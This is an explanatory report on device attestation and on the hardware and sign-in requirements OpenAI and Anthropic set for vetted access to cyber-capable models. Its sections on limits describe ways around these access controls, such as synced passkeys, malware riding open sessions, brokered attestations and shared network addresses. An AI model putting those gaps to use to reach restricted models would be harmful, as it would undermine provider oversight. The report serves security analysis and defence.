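# Device attestation and trusted endpoints as a condition of access to capable AI models

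## What a device can prove about itself

Device attestation lets a computer, a phone or a small security key give a distant service cryptographic evidence of who made it, which keys it holds and, in the fuller versions, what software it started with. Employers use it to keep unknown laptops off their networks, and app makers use it to block altered copies of their apps. Some AI companies now use related methods with their customers. They reserve certain models, or versions with some safeguards relaxed, for approved customers, and for part of that access they ask for hardware as well as a password. The hardware may be a physical security key, a device the customer's organisation controls, or a centrally managed computer.

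The companies have a reason to want this because they can see little about where requests come from. A request to a model provider contains some text and a credential, such as a browser session token or an API key, which is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. The credential identifies an account but not the person or machine using it, and a copy works as well as the original. Suppose a provider has approved a security researcher to use a model that helps find and exploit software flaws. If somebody in another country has copied her API key, his requests look much like hers. If malware on her laptop reads everything on the screen, nothing in her requests shows it.

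Attestation adds evidence about the machine to that credential. How much evidence it adds depends on what the provider asks for, and people use "attestation" to mean several quite different things, including a form someone has filled in.

### How remote attestation works

Device attestation relies on public-key signatures. A device generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It can use the private key to compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the public key can check that signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the private key. A manufacturer vouches for a device's public key by signing a message that contains it, and this signed message is called a certificate. Anyone who steals a copy of the private key can sign as the device, so the scheme is only as secure as the place where the key is stored. Attestation therefore needs special hardware,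 either a chip or an isolated part of the processor, that signs with the key but provides no way to read it out.

Remote attestation uses a key of this kind to sign a description of the machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for the process. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued it as an informational text and not as a formal standard. In this vocabulary, the attester is the device that produces the evidence, the verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and the relying party is the service that uses the verifier's result to decide whether to let the device in. One company can fill more than one role, so a model provider could run its own verifier or use somebody else's.

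The process begins when the researcher presses her laptop's power button, before any service has requested anything. Measuring a piece of software means computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system, before running it. The bootloader then does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system. Because each stage records the next one's hash before handing over control, a tampered stage cannot start before its own hash is recorded. The verifier has to take the manufacturer's word for the first stage, because no earlier stage measures it. That stage belongs to the root of trust, the hardware and manufacturer's key on which every later claim depends.

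On a PC the record goes into the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or firmware component that stores keys and also holds a set of registers for measurements. Software cannot write a value of its choosing into the start-up registers. It can only extend them:

new value = hash(old value ‖ measurement)

where ‖ means joining the two end to end. Each value depends on all the earlier measurements and on their order, so malware that loads late in the sequence cannot erase the trace of its own loading. The TPM does not go looking for anything, though. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, it relies on other components to feed it the measurements, and if the component doing the feeding is bad, so is the record.

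When the researcher signs in, the verifier sends her laptop a nonce, a random number it has not used before. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, which shows that the signature is new and stops an attacker from recording one good answer and replaying it. The measurements themselves can still be old: if the laptop has been running for three weeks, the new signature covers a record of how it started three weeks ago.

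The verifier then follows the certificates from the laptop's attestation key back to a manufacturer's key that it stored in advance. In the Windows version, described in Microsoft's *Zero Trust and Windows device health*, the laptop also sends a log of its start-up events, and the verifier replays the log, recomputing the hashes to check that they end at the values the TPM signed. Finally, it compares its findings with reference values, the known-good measurements that a manufacturer or software maker supplies. Either the device carries the result to the relying party, or the relying party forwards the raw evidence to the verifier and waits for an answer.

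Someone still has to decide whether to trust a device after checking its signed evidence. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the device, from trust, which is a choice somebody else makes about it. They write of showing that a system is in a good state "for some value of 'good'". In their example, a company that checks laptops before they join its network may want to admit only the ones it owns, rather than every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. A model provider would also need to check more than a laptop's health, since a criminal can buy a healthy laptop.

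### Four kinds of assurance

A provider whose access rules require "device security" may mean any of four things. These range from weak to strong evidence about the machine, and the researcher signs in differently under each.

The weakest is a declared control, in which her employer's security officer ticks a box or signs a contract stating that staff use encrypted laptops and strong sign-in. Providers may call this attesting too. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* covers protected hardware, but under attestation it also includes the documents companies use to record approved uses of AI models and support annual reviews. No hardware signs any of this. The provider gets a statement from an identifiable organisation, which gives it grounds to end the contract if the statement is false. A declaration can also cover matters that no chip can measure, such as whether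 the firm vets its staff or closes the accounts of people who leave. It does not show that the claim is true of a particular laptop or still true at the time of use, and a thief who has the researcher's password benefits from it as much as she does.

A stolen password alone does not open an account protected by a hardware-bound key. The researcher carries a security key, a small device that plugs into her laptop or taps against her phone. When she signs in, the provider's server sends a challenge, she touches the key, and the key signs the challenge. A passkey is a sign-in credential that replaces a password. OpenAI tells its users that some passkeys stay on one device, while others sync across several through a service such as iCloud Keychain. A synced passkey still spares her the password, but it exists in more than one place, so using it does not show that any particular piece of hardware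 is present.

A server cannot tell from a signature alone what produced it, because a program imitating a security key could also sign challenges. FIDO, the family of sign-in standards that security keys follow, deals with this through attestation. Under FIDO, the device checks the user's fingerprint or PIN and the server never sees either, so the service needs some reason to believe that the device does the checking properly. Birkholz and colleagues list this as one of the standard uses of remote attestation, with the security key as attester and the website as relying party. Phones can do something similar. Google's *Implement hardware-backed attestation for digital credentials* describes a hardware-signed report that a key is in protected storage and that nobody can export or clone it.

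So the provider learns that a genuine key of a known model was present and that somebody used it, but it learns nothing about the laptop. Malware can wait until the researcher has signed in and then work through her open session without needing the key. The provider also cannot tell who touched the key, since the researcher could have lent it to a colleague.

The next step up is to check the laptop itself. The researcher's employer bought it and enrolled it in a device management service, which lets the firm set password rules, push updates and wipe the machine if she loses it. Enrolment can depend on attestation. When a managed Apple device applies for a certificate from the organisation's server, Apple lets the server first confirm that the device is genuine Apple hardware, that it is one specific device, that the organisation's service manages it, that it has certain properties such as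 a given serial number, and that the private key cannot leave it. If sign-in then requires this certificate, neither someone who steals the researcher's password nor the researcher herself can use it to sign in from another computer, including her personal one.

Enrolment shows less about the laptop's condition than the phrase "compliant device" suggests. Microsoft's *Device compliance settings for Windows in Intune* lists the conditions an administrator can set in Intune, Microsoft's management service. For some, including disk encryption and Secure Boot (which blocks start-up software that lacks a valid signature), Intune uses the hardware-backed start-up record. For others, such as the firewall and antivirus software, it relies on the status that Windows reports. The list includes both kinds of check for disk encryption, and Microsoft recommends the TPM-backed one as more robust. The two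 agree on a healthy machine but differ when an attacker controls the operating system, and therefore what it reports, which is the situation compliance checks are meant to detect. Google similarly warns administrators of Android devices that, where the hardware-backed check is unavailable, somebody may have taken full control of the phone's software without the remaining checks detecting it.

The management service that checks the laptop belongs to the customer, not to the AI company. If the researcher reaches the model through her employer's sign-in system, the provider normally sees only that the sign-in succeeded, not the evidence behind it. Even if her employer has verified the laptop with sound cryptography, the provider still has only a declared control unless it asks for that evidence or for a certificate based on it.

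The fullest kind of assurance is attestation of the software state, in which the provider, or a verifier it trusts, receives the signed start-up record. This would show that the researcher's laptop started with known firmware, a known bootloader and a known kernel, with its main protections switched on. It can expose malware that installs itself underneath the operating system, which ordinary antivirus software has trouble detecting. But it misses nearly everything that happens after start-up. A malicious browser extension, or a program that she installs and runs with her own permissions, doesn't change the start-up measurements. Designers can extend the chain by having the kernel measure each application before it runs, but then somebody has to maintain reference values for every version of every application.

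A matching measurement is also only as reassuring as the software it matches. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM specification, says that a software hash is meaningful only once it is connected to something real, such as an audit. It adds that somebody must act on the result. If a verifier only logs its findings and nobody reads them, it has no effect on security.

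The evidence may also come from one machine and the requests from another. In *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026), a talk for developers, an Apple engineer acknowledges that a compromised device could still pass attestation and act as a broker, supplying valid attestations to altered copies of an app on other devices. To help detect this, Apple gives developers an approximate count of the keys each device has attested for their app in the past 30 days. It advises them to investigate a spike but not to block anyone on that count alone, because reinstalling the app or restoring the device also raises it.

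A cheap security key is enough to stop a thief with a stolen password, so the fourth kind is not always the best defence. An attested laptop keeps him out only if the provider has also tied the account to the user's own laptop or her employer's fleet. Otherwise, he can pass by signing in from his own well-kept laptop.

### What the main platforms offer in 2026

Windows 11 requires TPM 2.0 on both new and upgraded devices (Intel, 2022), and some AMD and Intel processors now contain Pluton, a security processor that runs Microsoft's own software and serves as the root of trust inside the main chip. Microsoft also supplies the services that check the device and control access. A cloud attestation service checks the TPM's evidence and returns a report, which the laptop passes to Intune. Intune compares the report with the employer's rules, and Conditional Access then allows or refuses the sign-in.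 Because the evidence is recorded at start-up, an employee who turns on disk encryption because the rules require it can remain non-compliant until she restarts the machine.

Virtual machines are a larger gap. Microsoft's *Windows enrollment attestation*, which describes how Intune checks a computer's TPM as it enrols, says the feature works only on physical devices. Azure virtual machines and Microsoft's rented cloud PCs cannot use it, even if they have a virtual TPM. This is a problem for the researcher in the example, since people often study malware in a virtual machine to protect their physical computer.

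Managed Device Attestation, one of Apple's two attestation services, is for organisations. On the Mac, it requires macOS 14 or later and an Apple processor. The keys are stored in the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of the chip. According to Apple's table of properties, a Mac can attest its serial number, operating system version and secure-boot setting, whether System Integrity Protection (which stops unauthorised code from altering system files) is on, and whether the machine allows third-party kernel extensions. In a 2022 conference session that Nonstrict transcribed, Apple told administrators that accepting these facts means trusting the Secure Enclave and Apple's attestation servers, which check the company's manufacturing records.

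The Apple service has two limits that would make it harder to base an access rule on it. A management service can use its device query to force a fresh attestation only once every seven days per device, and it gets a stored one in between. When an attestation fails, the management service also cannot find out why. A network fault, counterfeit hardware and a compromised machine all produce the same missing answer, and only the device could explain the failure, but the device may itself be compromised. Apple suggests lowering a device's trust score after a failure, with consequences ranging from a manual investigation to a refusal of access or a wipe. A model provider would have to decide how to treat a paying customer whose attestation failed, possibly only because of bad Wi-Fi.

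App Attest, the other Apple service, is for app developers and does not require an employer. Apple added Mac support in 2026 with macOS 27. Workbrew's *Beyond WWDC* notes that macOS 27 runs only on Macs with Apple's own processors. An app has the Secure Enclave create a key pair, the developer's server sends a one-time challenge, and an Apple service validates data about the hardware before issuing the attestation. The app can then sign individual requests with the key without contacting Apple again. The server checks each signature and a counter that must increase with each request, so it rejects a copy of an earlier request.

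The Mac version has an extra condition, because a Mac's owner can switch off protections that an iPhone's owner cannot. Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server* tells developers to trust a Mac's key only if its access policy has the exact value that means System Integrity Protection and the strictest start-up setting are both on. An AI company that ships a Mac app could then tie each request to a genuine Mac with these protections on, whoever owns it. The service works only for apps, so it would not cover the researcher when she uses the model in a browser or from a script she wrote.

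Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* says that if an Android key's certificates lead back to Google's root key, and Google has revoked none of them, the key is in hardware "that Google believes to be secure" and has the properties that the certificate describes. According to Google's *Key and ID attestation*, those properties can include whether the phone's bootloader is locked, whether its start-up software passed verification, and how recent its security patches are. A new root key came into use in February 2026, and phones that launch with Android 16 receive their attestation keys over the network instead of from the factory. Factory keys can leak, and Google publishes a list of the ones it has revoked. Network delivery lets Google revoke a key for a single device.

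Most app developers use attestation through Play Integrity, a packaged service with three grades. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* defines these grades for recent phones. Basic integrity means that the check took place on a physical Android device, possibly one with altered software, and Google says it cannot guarantee that such a device is not acting as a proxy for something else. Device integrity requires a locked bootloader and a certified version of Android. Strong integrity also requires a security update within the past year. Google estimated that this last condition, new in May 2025, would cut the number of "strong" responses by about 14.5 per cent. Phones that fail only this condition are out of date but no less genuine, so a provider choosing among the grades has to decide whether recent updates matter to it.

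Android's hardware attestation can cover software that Google did not certify. The signed record includes the key that verified the operating system. GrapheneOS, which makes an alternative version of Android, uses hardware attestation directly in its own checking app, Auditor. The chip can sign a record for such a phone, so whether a service accepts the phone depends on the verifier's policy.

Linux runs on the same PCs as Windows, and their TPMs can record a Linux start-up as well as a Windows one, but no single company publishes reference values for every Linux kernel in use and runs a verifier that outsiders can call. An employer can attest the Linux machines it has set up itself because it knows what they should contain. An AI company has no obvious counterpart to App Attest or Play Integrity for checking a stranger's Linux laptop. The same difficulty has come up in the European Union's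 age-verification project, where a maintainer confirmed that hardware-bound attestation was mandatory. *Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026) collected objections to the project, including critics' questions about what would become of Linux and independent versions of Android.

### Attestation from the provider to the user

The evidence a device sends when it attests can reveal serial numbers and exact software versions, and an attacker who learns that a laptop runs weak firmware can target that weakness. Birkholz and colleagues therefore say that a device may require the verifier to attest itself first, before the device sends anything sensitive. They also mention schemes that remove identifying details and prove only that a device belongs to a large set of acceptable ones.

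The researcher has a stronger reason to want evidence from the provider. She may be sending it details of a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and a promise alone about how its servers handle those details is another declared control. A trusted execution environment, a part of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine, could improve on that promise. According to RAND's page, it keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts them only for the computation itself, which protects them even if somebody has compromised the server's operating system. The environment can also attest to the code it is running, so her laptop could in principle check the server before sending the prompt. AI models run mostly on separate accelerator chips, so the protection has to extend beyond the main processor. Trusted Computing Group reports that newer accelerators support an encrypted link that ends inside the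 protected environment, out of the host system's reach.

Attestation can also control access to the model itself when the model runs on the customer's hardware. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that ships an encrypted machine-learning model and releases the key only to a device that has attested successfully. The attestation then protects the model from the customer, among others.

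Server attestation has the same weak points as laptop attestation, except that the researcher is now checking the provider. The researcher learns little from a hash of the server's software unless someone independent has examined that software, and she cannot see the provider's build process. Trusted Computing Group favours audits that many customers can share, and public logs of every version deployed. Such a log stops an operator from deploying a malicious build and hiding it later, but does not guarantee that anyone has read the code. An attacker who controls the host machine can also sometimes use subtle leaks, known as side channels, to infer what happens inside the protected environment without breaking the encryption.

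## What OpenAI and Anthropic require in December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each run a programme that gives approved customers more help with cybersecurity than the general public. Their ordinary models refuse many requests for attack code, and separate filters block others, because a criminal could use the answers. These safeguards also hinder security testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Both companies therefore sort applicants into access tiers that determine which models they can use and which safeguards the company relaxes for them. The rules for these tiers include requirements about the customer's hardware.

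OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak, or Trusted Access for Cyber, and has two tiers. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue to most security teams for defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that an update fixes a security flaw. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for cybersecurity. It covers penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone break into its own systems, and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw.

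Red allows far more attack work than Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of how often the company's models complied with advanced requests, such as getting round a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, complied with 1.5 per cent of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, complied with 95.0 per cent. Blue makes more difference to defensive tasks, which the test did not cover. On OpenAI's newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue customers have the same safeguards as everybody else.

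### Individuals at OpenAI

Suppose the security researcher from the previous section works for herself. She can apply only for Blue, since OpenAI now reserves Red for organisations, apart from a few individuals who hold it as an exception. She must be at least 18, live somewhere OpenAI offers Daybreak and pay for an eligible plan. She must also turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security, register a physical security key and pass an identity check. On the application page, she must finish the account-security steps before she can start the identity check.

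The setting described in OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* switches off passwords, sign-in codes sent by email or text message, and account recovery by email for a personal ChatGPT account. It also makes sessions expire sooner. The user needs at least two passkeys or security keys, one of which must work across devices. The setting itself does not require special hardware, since two suitable passkeys are enough.

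Daybreak is stricter. At least one of the researcher's sign-in methods must be a physical key that follows the FIDO2 standard. According to OpenAI's buying advice, the key model must have a current FIDO2 certification, its private keys must be impossible to export, and the key must supply signed information about its model at registration that OpenAI can verify. If her browser asks whether to share this information, she has to agree.

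That last condition is true remote attestation, but OpenAI accepts it only from a narrow range of devices. A passkey stored on a phone or computer does not count, even though many phones and computers can keep keys in protected hardware. OpenAI also currently rejects two physical key models from TrustKey, the T110 and T120, without giving a reason.

OpenAI lets the researcher keep other passkeys on the account, including synced ones, and does not say in its setup instructions whether she can reach Daybreak after signing in with one of those. She chooses in a separate step which hardware keys to use for Daybreak, which suggests that OpenAI asks for one of them later. If it doesn't, someone who takes over the cloud account that syncs her passkeys may be able to reach Daybreak without a hardware key, and the check at registration shows only that she once had a suitable one.

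If she turns off Advanced Account Security or removes her last qualifying key, she can lose her approval, and to get it back she has to repeat the identity check and go through another review. If she loses her key, she can use a backup key or one of the recovery keys she saved during setup. Using a recovery key starts a 48-hour wait before she can get back in. OpenAI's support staff cannot shorten this process by resetting a password or adding a new sign-in method, and someone who loses every key may lose the account permanently.

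### Organisations at OpenAI

These requirements need not apply to the researcher if she works for a security firm that applies in its own name. Advanced Account Security isn't available on enterprise-managed accounts. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different process, which starts with an intake form. Persona, an identity-verification company, then emails the firm's contact to verify the business, and OpenAI does its own eligibility and suitability checks. Approval applies only to specified models, people and accounts. After approval, the relaxed safeguards stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular staff roles or for a particular API project, a subdivision of the firm's account with its own API keys.

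Belonging to a workspace does not always put someone on this path. A person with individual Blue approval who also belongs to a ChatGPT Business workspace must still meet the individual rules, including the hardware key requirement.

For Red, the firm must enforce single sign-on, so that its staff reach OpenAI through the firm's own sign-in system. When someone leaves, the firm can then cut off their access in one place. The requirement largely leaves open how staff sign in to that system, which might require a security key on a managed laptop or only a password and a text message. Earlier, in April and May 2026, OpenAI announced that organisations could attest that their single sign-on included phishing-resistant authentication, meaning methods such as passkeys that check the site is genuine before they respond. The onboarding guide, which sets out the single sign-on requirement for Red,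 does not mention phishing resistance.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialised model, on November 5, 2026 (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). A firm with Red approval needs a second approval to use it. To use it through the API, the firm must by default also give OpenAI a list of network addresses and send its requests from those. OpenAI can check the address itself on every request, so a thief who copies the firm's API key and uses it from home will fail the check. But an address identifies a network connection, which a whole office may share, so malware on a laptop inside the firm would also send its requests from an approved address.

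### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access. Defense Access covers much the same work as Daybreak Blue and is the only tier open to individuals. Red Team Access is for penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that carry transfers between banks. The tiers apply to the same models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, but differ in how far Anthropic relaxes the safeguards.

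Individual applicants prove who they are with a physical identity document such as a passport, and Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie. The published rules do not require a hardware key from individuals. Organisations must be able to "attest" that they have the security controls Anthropic lists in place, so these controls are self-declared.

Higher tiers have more requirements. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password, and API keys that the customer replaces at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, the second proof must be phishing-resistant. The organisation must also use company-domain accounts and devices it controls, restrict outbound network traffic, and run background checks. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection. The page does not define how an organisation-controlled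 device differs from a managed one. On an ordinary reading, a laptop that the firm bought and gave to the researcher would be organisation-controlled, and it would also be managed once the firm enrolled it in a management service.

Anthropic gives conflicting instructions about API keys in the upper two tiers. Its application checklist includes replacing keys every week, but its instructions for enabling access in the Claude Console, where developers manage their API accounts, require customers to turn them off. A Console workspace stays inactive until it meets the tier's settings, so in practice customers probably have to turn keys off.

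From December 15, 2026, Defense Access requires phishing-resistant authentication and no longer accepts static or long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends moving to workload identity, which gives a running program a short-lived credential, so there is no lasting key to steal. This gives Defense Access, the lowest tier, the same sign-in rules as the tiers above it, but adds no requirements for the user's laptop.

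Applicants for the upper tiers must submit evidence as well as declarations. An in-house red team, which attacks its own employer's systems to test them, needs proof of a working security programme. A current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report qualifies, and both involve an outside auditor examining the organisation's security. Applicants can also use evidence that reveals much less about staff laptops, such as a paid bug bounty that has run for a year. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a published flaw. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government. It caps Red Team Access at 75 approved users and Specialized Access at 25.

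The table sets the two programmes side by side. "Declared" marks a control that the customer says it has.

| Access | Who can apply | Identity and approval | Sign-in, credentials and network | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue, individual | Adults with an eligible paid plan | Identity check, then review | Advanced Account Security | Physical FIDO2 key; OpenAI verifies its model at registration |
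| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue, organisation | Organisations | Business verification, then review | Administrator turns access on by role or API project | No rule in the onboarding guide |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | As for Blue, plus separate Red approval | Enforced single sign-on | No rule in the onboarding guide |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber | Organisations with Red | Further approval for this model | As for Red; by default, approved network addresses for API use | No rule in the onboarding guide |
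| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Business or individual verification | Declared: multi-factor authentication, API keys replaced weekly. From December 15: phishing-resistant authentication, no static or long-lived API keys | None listed |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Business verification, plus evidence of security work | Declared: phishing-resistant authentication, company-domain accounts, outbound network controls, background checks. API keys replaced weekly or turned off | Declared: organisation-controlled devices |
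| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government | As for Red Team Access, plus declared single sign-on | Declared: organisation-controlled devices, and managed devices with malware protection |

### How the rules reached this point

OpenAI began by announcing in April 2025 that it would verify people's identities against government documents, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. Forrester's report on that announcement, *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, says the rule applied to organisations that wanted the newest models. Forrester expected the rule to help OpenAI keep out developers from hostile countries, protect its models from copying, and trace a harmful answer back to a real person. The document check happens once and does not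 stop someone from taking over the account later.

Rules about how members sign in came a year later, with three deadlines that do not all apply to the same requirement.

The first deadline was June 1, 2026. OpenAI announced on April 30, in *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), that individuals using its most capable and permissive cyber models would have to turn on the new setting by then. Members could comply without buying anything, because the setting accepted passkeys stored in software. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) repeated the rule a week later, along with the alternative for organisations.

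The second deadline was September 1, by which individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey, as Mitchell (2026) reported on July 13 in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*. Those without one would keep their ChatGPT accounts but "fall back to default model access" (FIDO Alliance, *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*). On August 10, when OpenAI introduced the names Blue and Red, it said the requirement would cover all individual accounts in the programme. Yubico (2026), which makes security keys and sells a discounted pair to OpenAI's users, announced on September 1 that the rule was in force for all members. That overstates the rule's reach, because organisations have a separate path.

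OpenAI's help pages now give October 1 as the deadline for existing individual users to comply and keep their access. They don't explain the extra month. Because the deadline applies only to existing users, the extra month may have been a grace period for members who were slow to get a key.

Eligibility for Red also changed. According to the August announcement, both tiers were open to approved individuals and organisations, but by late 2026 OpenAI was telling individuals that they could not apply for Red.

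Anthropic, by contrast, started with a few large organisations responsible for critical software. In April 2026 it gave them Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, under the name Project Glasswing. A separate verification programme already let vetted customers use less capable models with fewer refusals. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that this programme would grow to include Mythos models and that Glasswing was expanding to protectors of important infrastructure who met "strict security control requirements". Anthropic introduced the three tiers in October.

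Under an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, existing members keep their current access and security terms for the models they already use. For the newer models, they move to one of the three tiers, and Glasswing members go to Specialized Access without a new approval. Two firms doing similar work could therefore be under different security rules, depending on when they joined and which model they use.

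### Biology, cloud platforms and finished products

OpenAI also relaxes safeguards for approved customers in the life sciences. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article on the preview of that model family, reported that the company planned to reserve the riskiest biological, chemical and cyber capabilities for vetted organisations. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes such a scheme for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. Members get more detailed answers on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, but OpenAI still blocks anything associated with weapons. It considers an applicant's biosafety and security controls and the intended use before granting access. It doesn't say which security controls count, and it publishes no rule about keys or laptops. The programme is small, and customers apply through their account representative,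 so OpenAI may settle such details privately with each institution.

Customers can also reach the models through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic accepts applications from users of its models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms, and OpenAI offers Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic and OpenAI still decide which customers to approve, but a thief could also get in through an approved customer's cloud account, so the cloud company's sign-in rules matter too. Google Cloud, for example, is phasing in two-step verification for all customers, whether or not they use AI models.

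Anthropic also protects against misuse by giving many users a model's results without direct access to the model. It argued in August that the risk is greatest when a user can steer a model directly, and much lower when the user receives only a particular result, such as a suggested patch. Its Claude Security product scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns findings and proposed fixes, but the customer cannot use it to ask for an exploit. A stolen account for such a product is less useful to an attacker, so there is less reason to check the device behind it.

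### Who verifies what

The published rules of the two programmes require hardware-signed evidence only from OpenAI's individual members, and only about a security key. OpenAI and Anthropic can confirm several other requirements on their own servers: the network address a request comes from, the expiry date of an API key, and the number of users in a workspace. They check identity and business registration against documents. Anthropic accepts the customer's declaration about the condition of a laptop, and OpenAI's guide for organisations does not cover laptop condition. Neither company asks in its published rules for a signed record of the software a laptop loaded at startup.

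OpenAI applies its strictest hardware check to the customers who get the least capability. An independent researcher must show OpenAI a genuine security key to use Blue, under which GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2 per cent of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. A penetration tester at an approved firm can use the model that completed 95 per cent, and her employer decides whether she has to use a security key. OpenAI does not spell out the reason for the difference, but a plausible one is that a firm usually has a security department, its own sign-in system and a contract it can lose. A person working alone may have none of these, and OpenAI can check a key without them. In August, OpenAI listed "legal attestations" among its means of controlling access, along with identity checks, account security and monitoring.

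Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's identity verification uses "additional trust signals such as device health". The article does not explain the phrase, and OpenAI's setup instructions for Daybreak do not list device health as a requirement. The phrase could refer to an inspection of the applicant's machine, or it could equally refer to the fraud signals that identity-checking services commonly collect from a browser or phone, such as signs of an emulator. Either way, Biometric Update places the check in the verification stage, before access begins, so it would not show that the machine was still in good order when the researcher used the model weeks later.

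The October version of Anthropic's programme page refers customers to a separate help article, *CVP Security Requirements*, for the full requirements of each tier. That article may define a managed device more precisely or require evidence of one. On the main page, Anthropic asks applicants for links and documents to support their identity and professional record, but only for a declaration about devices.

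## The case for requiring a hardware key

OpenAI's rule for individual Daybreak members could serve as a general policy. The provider would check each person's identity, tie the account to a small physical key, and let the person work on any computer. On this view, the main danger to an approved account is that somebody steals, buys or borrows its login credentials. A key makes all three harder without requiring the provider to inspect anyone's laptop.

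OpenAI, Yubico and the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the sign-in standard, have all promoted this approach, and they have interests in common. Yubico sells the keys, and in a release to investors it announced its "significant role in securing the AI frontier". OpenAI recently joined the Alliance, according to an unsigned article on the Alliance's website. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though they don't make the argument wrong.

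### Why a fake website gets nothing it can use

Suppose the researcher receives an email saying that her account is about to lapse, with a link to a convincing copy of OpenAI's sign-in page. If she signs in with a password and a code sent by text message, she types both into the fake page, and a criminal enters them on the real site a few seconds later. Google's *New research* (2019) shows such a page that tested the victim's password in real time and then asked for the text-message code.

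A user signing in with FIDO2 types nothing that an attacker could use. When she first registers her security key with OpenAI, the device generates a new key pair for that website alone. The private key stays on the device and the server stores the public key (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026, *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*). At each later sign-in, the server sends a new challenge, and her browser adds the address of the site she is actually visiting. She enters her PIN and touches the security key, which signs a message covering both the challenge and the address. The server then checks that the signature is valid, that the challenge is the one it just sent, and that the address is its own.

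The fake page cannot get a signature that OpenAI's server will accept. The researcher's security key holds no private key for the fake address, and her browser will not let the page ask for the one created for OpenAI's address. Even if the criminal obtained a signature, the server would reject it because it would cover the wrong address. She does not need to spot the misspelt address, because her browser checks it for her.

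Microsoft states in *World Passkey Day* (2026) that passkey users "can't be tricked into signing in to a malicious lookalike website". Berladskyy and Aßmuth tried two attacks of their own and concluded, slightly more cautiously, that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true" and that a successful attack takes substantial effort and resources.

All of this also applies to a passkey saved on her phone, so OpenAI's earlier rule, which accepted software passkeys, was enough to address phishing. The argument for a separate physical key is that a software passkey can be copied.

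### What attestation of the key's model adds

Malware can sometimes copy a passkey that a computer stores in software. In August 2026, TechSpot's *Researchers found a way to steal passkeys straight out of Chrome's memory* reported that Unit 42, a security research team, had shown that malware on a PC could read passkey data stored in Chrome. A hardware security key is built to prevent such copying.

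OpenAI relies on attestation at registration to tell a security key from software imitating one. The manufacturer puts a separate attestation key inside the device, which uses it to sign the new public key together with an identifier for its model. OpenAI can then follow the certificates back to the manufacturer and check whether that model is acceptable. Because thousands of devices usually share an attestation key, OpenAI learns which model the researcher owns but not which individual device. OpenAI also points buyers to the FIDO Alliance's directory of certified products, where they can check whether a model is certified before buying it.

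With attestation, OpenAI knows that nobody can copy the secret on a hardware key, unless that model of key turns out to have a flaw. This helps prevent sharing by the account's owner as well as theft. Without attestation, the owner could register a passkey from a program written to export it and send copies to ten friends, and the server would accept all their sign-ins. If every sign-in to the restricted models requires an attested key, each friend who wants to sign in independently needs a physical key registered to the account.

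### Stolen and resold accounts

There is already a trade in ordinary AI accounts. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026), researchers found allegedly stolen credentials for 20 million ChatGPT accounts circulating online. Separately, hackers used a compromised third-party AI account to get into internal systems at Vercel, a web-hosting company.

Passwords make compromised accounts easy to resell. A seller can test millions of them automatically, keep the ones that work, and sell the same list to any number of buyers. Yubico's *OpenAI mandates hardware-backed passkeys for Trusted Access Cyber members* argues that hardware keys disrupt the business of "creating, validating, and reselling compromised accounts", and the article on the FIDO Alliance's site makes the same argument in nearly the same words. Neither gives figures, but hardware keys would raise sellers'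 costs because a protected account has no password to test. To sell one, the owner has to post a key to the buyer or register a key the buyer already has, and the buyer cannot copy that key for resale.

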